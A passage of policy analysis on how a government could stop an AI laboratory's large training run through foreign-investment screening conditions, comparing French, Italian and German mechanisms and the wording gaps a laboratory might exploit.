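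These measures stop a training run indirectly. The minister gives an order to the fund, the fund uses its votes to make the board act, the board instructs or replaces the chief executive, and the chief executive tells the engineers to stop. The fund can force this through because it holds 60 percent of the votes, and it has a strong reason to, because it could be fined €1 billion, twice what it paid. Stopping the run might take a day if the managers cooperate and several weeks if they resist.

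The premise most likely to fail is the one about the condition's wording. If the condition had only required the fund to keep the weights in France and stay out of the laboratory's research, a run a hundred times larger than the last one would not breach it, and the minister would be in the same position as in the case of the French-owned laboratory. Even a condition that covered runs "above 10²⁶ operations" could fail if it omitted the word "planned", because the laboratory could claim on day 22 that it had performed only 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations so far and had nothing to report.

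The condition also limits how long the pause can last. Once officials have verified that the weights are adequately secure, the laboratory has met the condition and can resume the run from a saved copy.

If the laboratory were in Turin instead of Grenoble, an Italian condition could bind it directly, without going through the fund. The cabinet could order the laboratory to undo the breach, and the laboratory would face its own fine. In Germany, the ministry can appoint an independent expert to monitor a buyer's obligations and can demand regular reports at the expense of those bound by the obligations. An expert with access to the computing records might notice the run on day 1 instead of day 20. If the ministry had grounds to withdraw its clearance, its four-month period for issuing new restrictions would start again. That would give it time to prohibit the purchase, but it would probably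 not decide on the run before day 90 unless it hurried.
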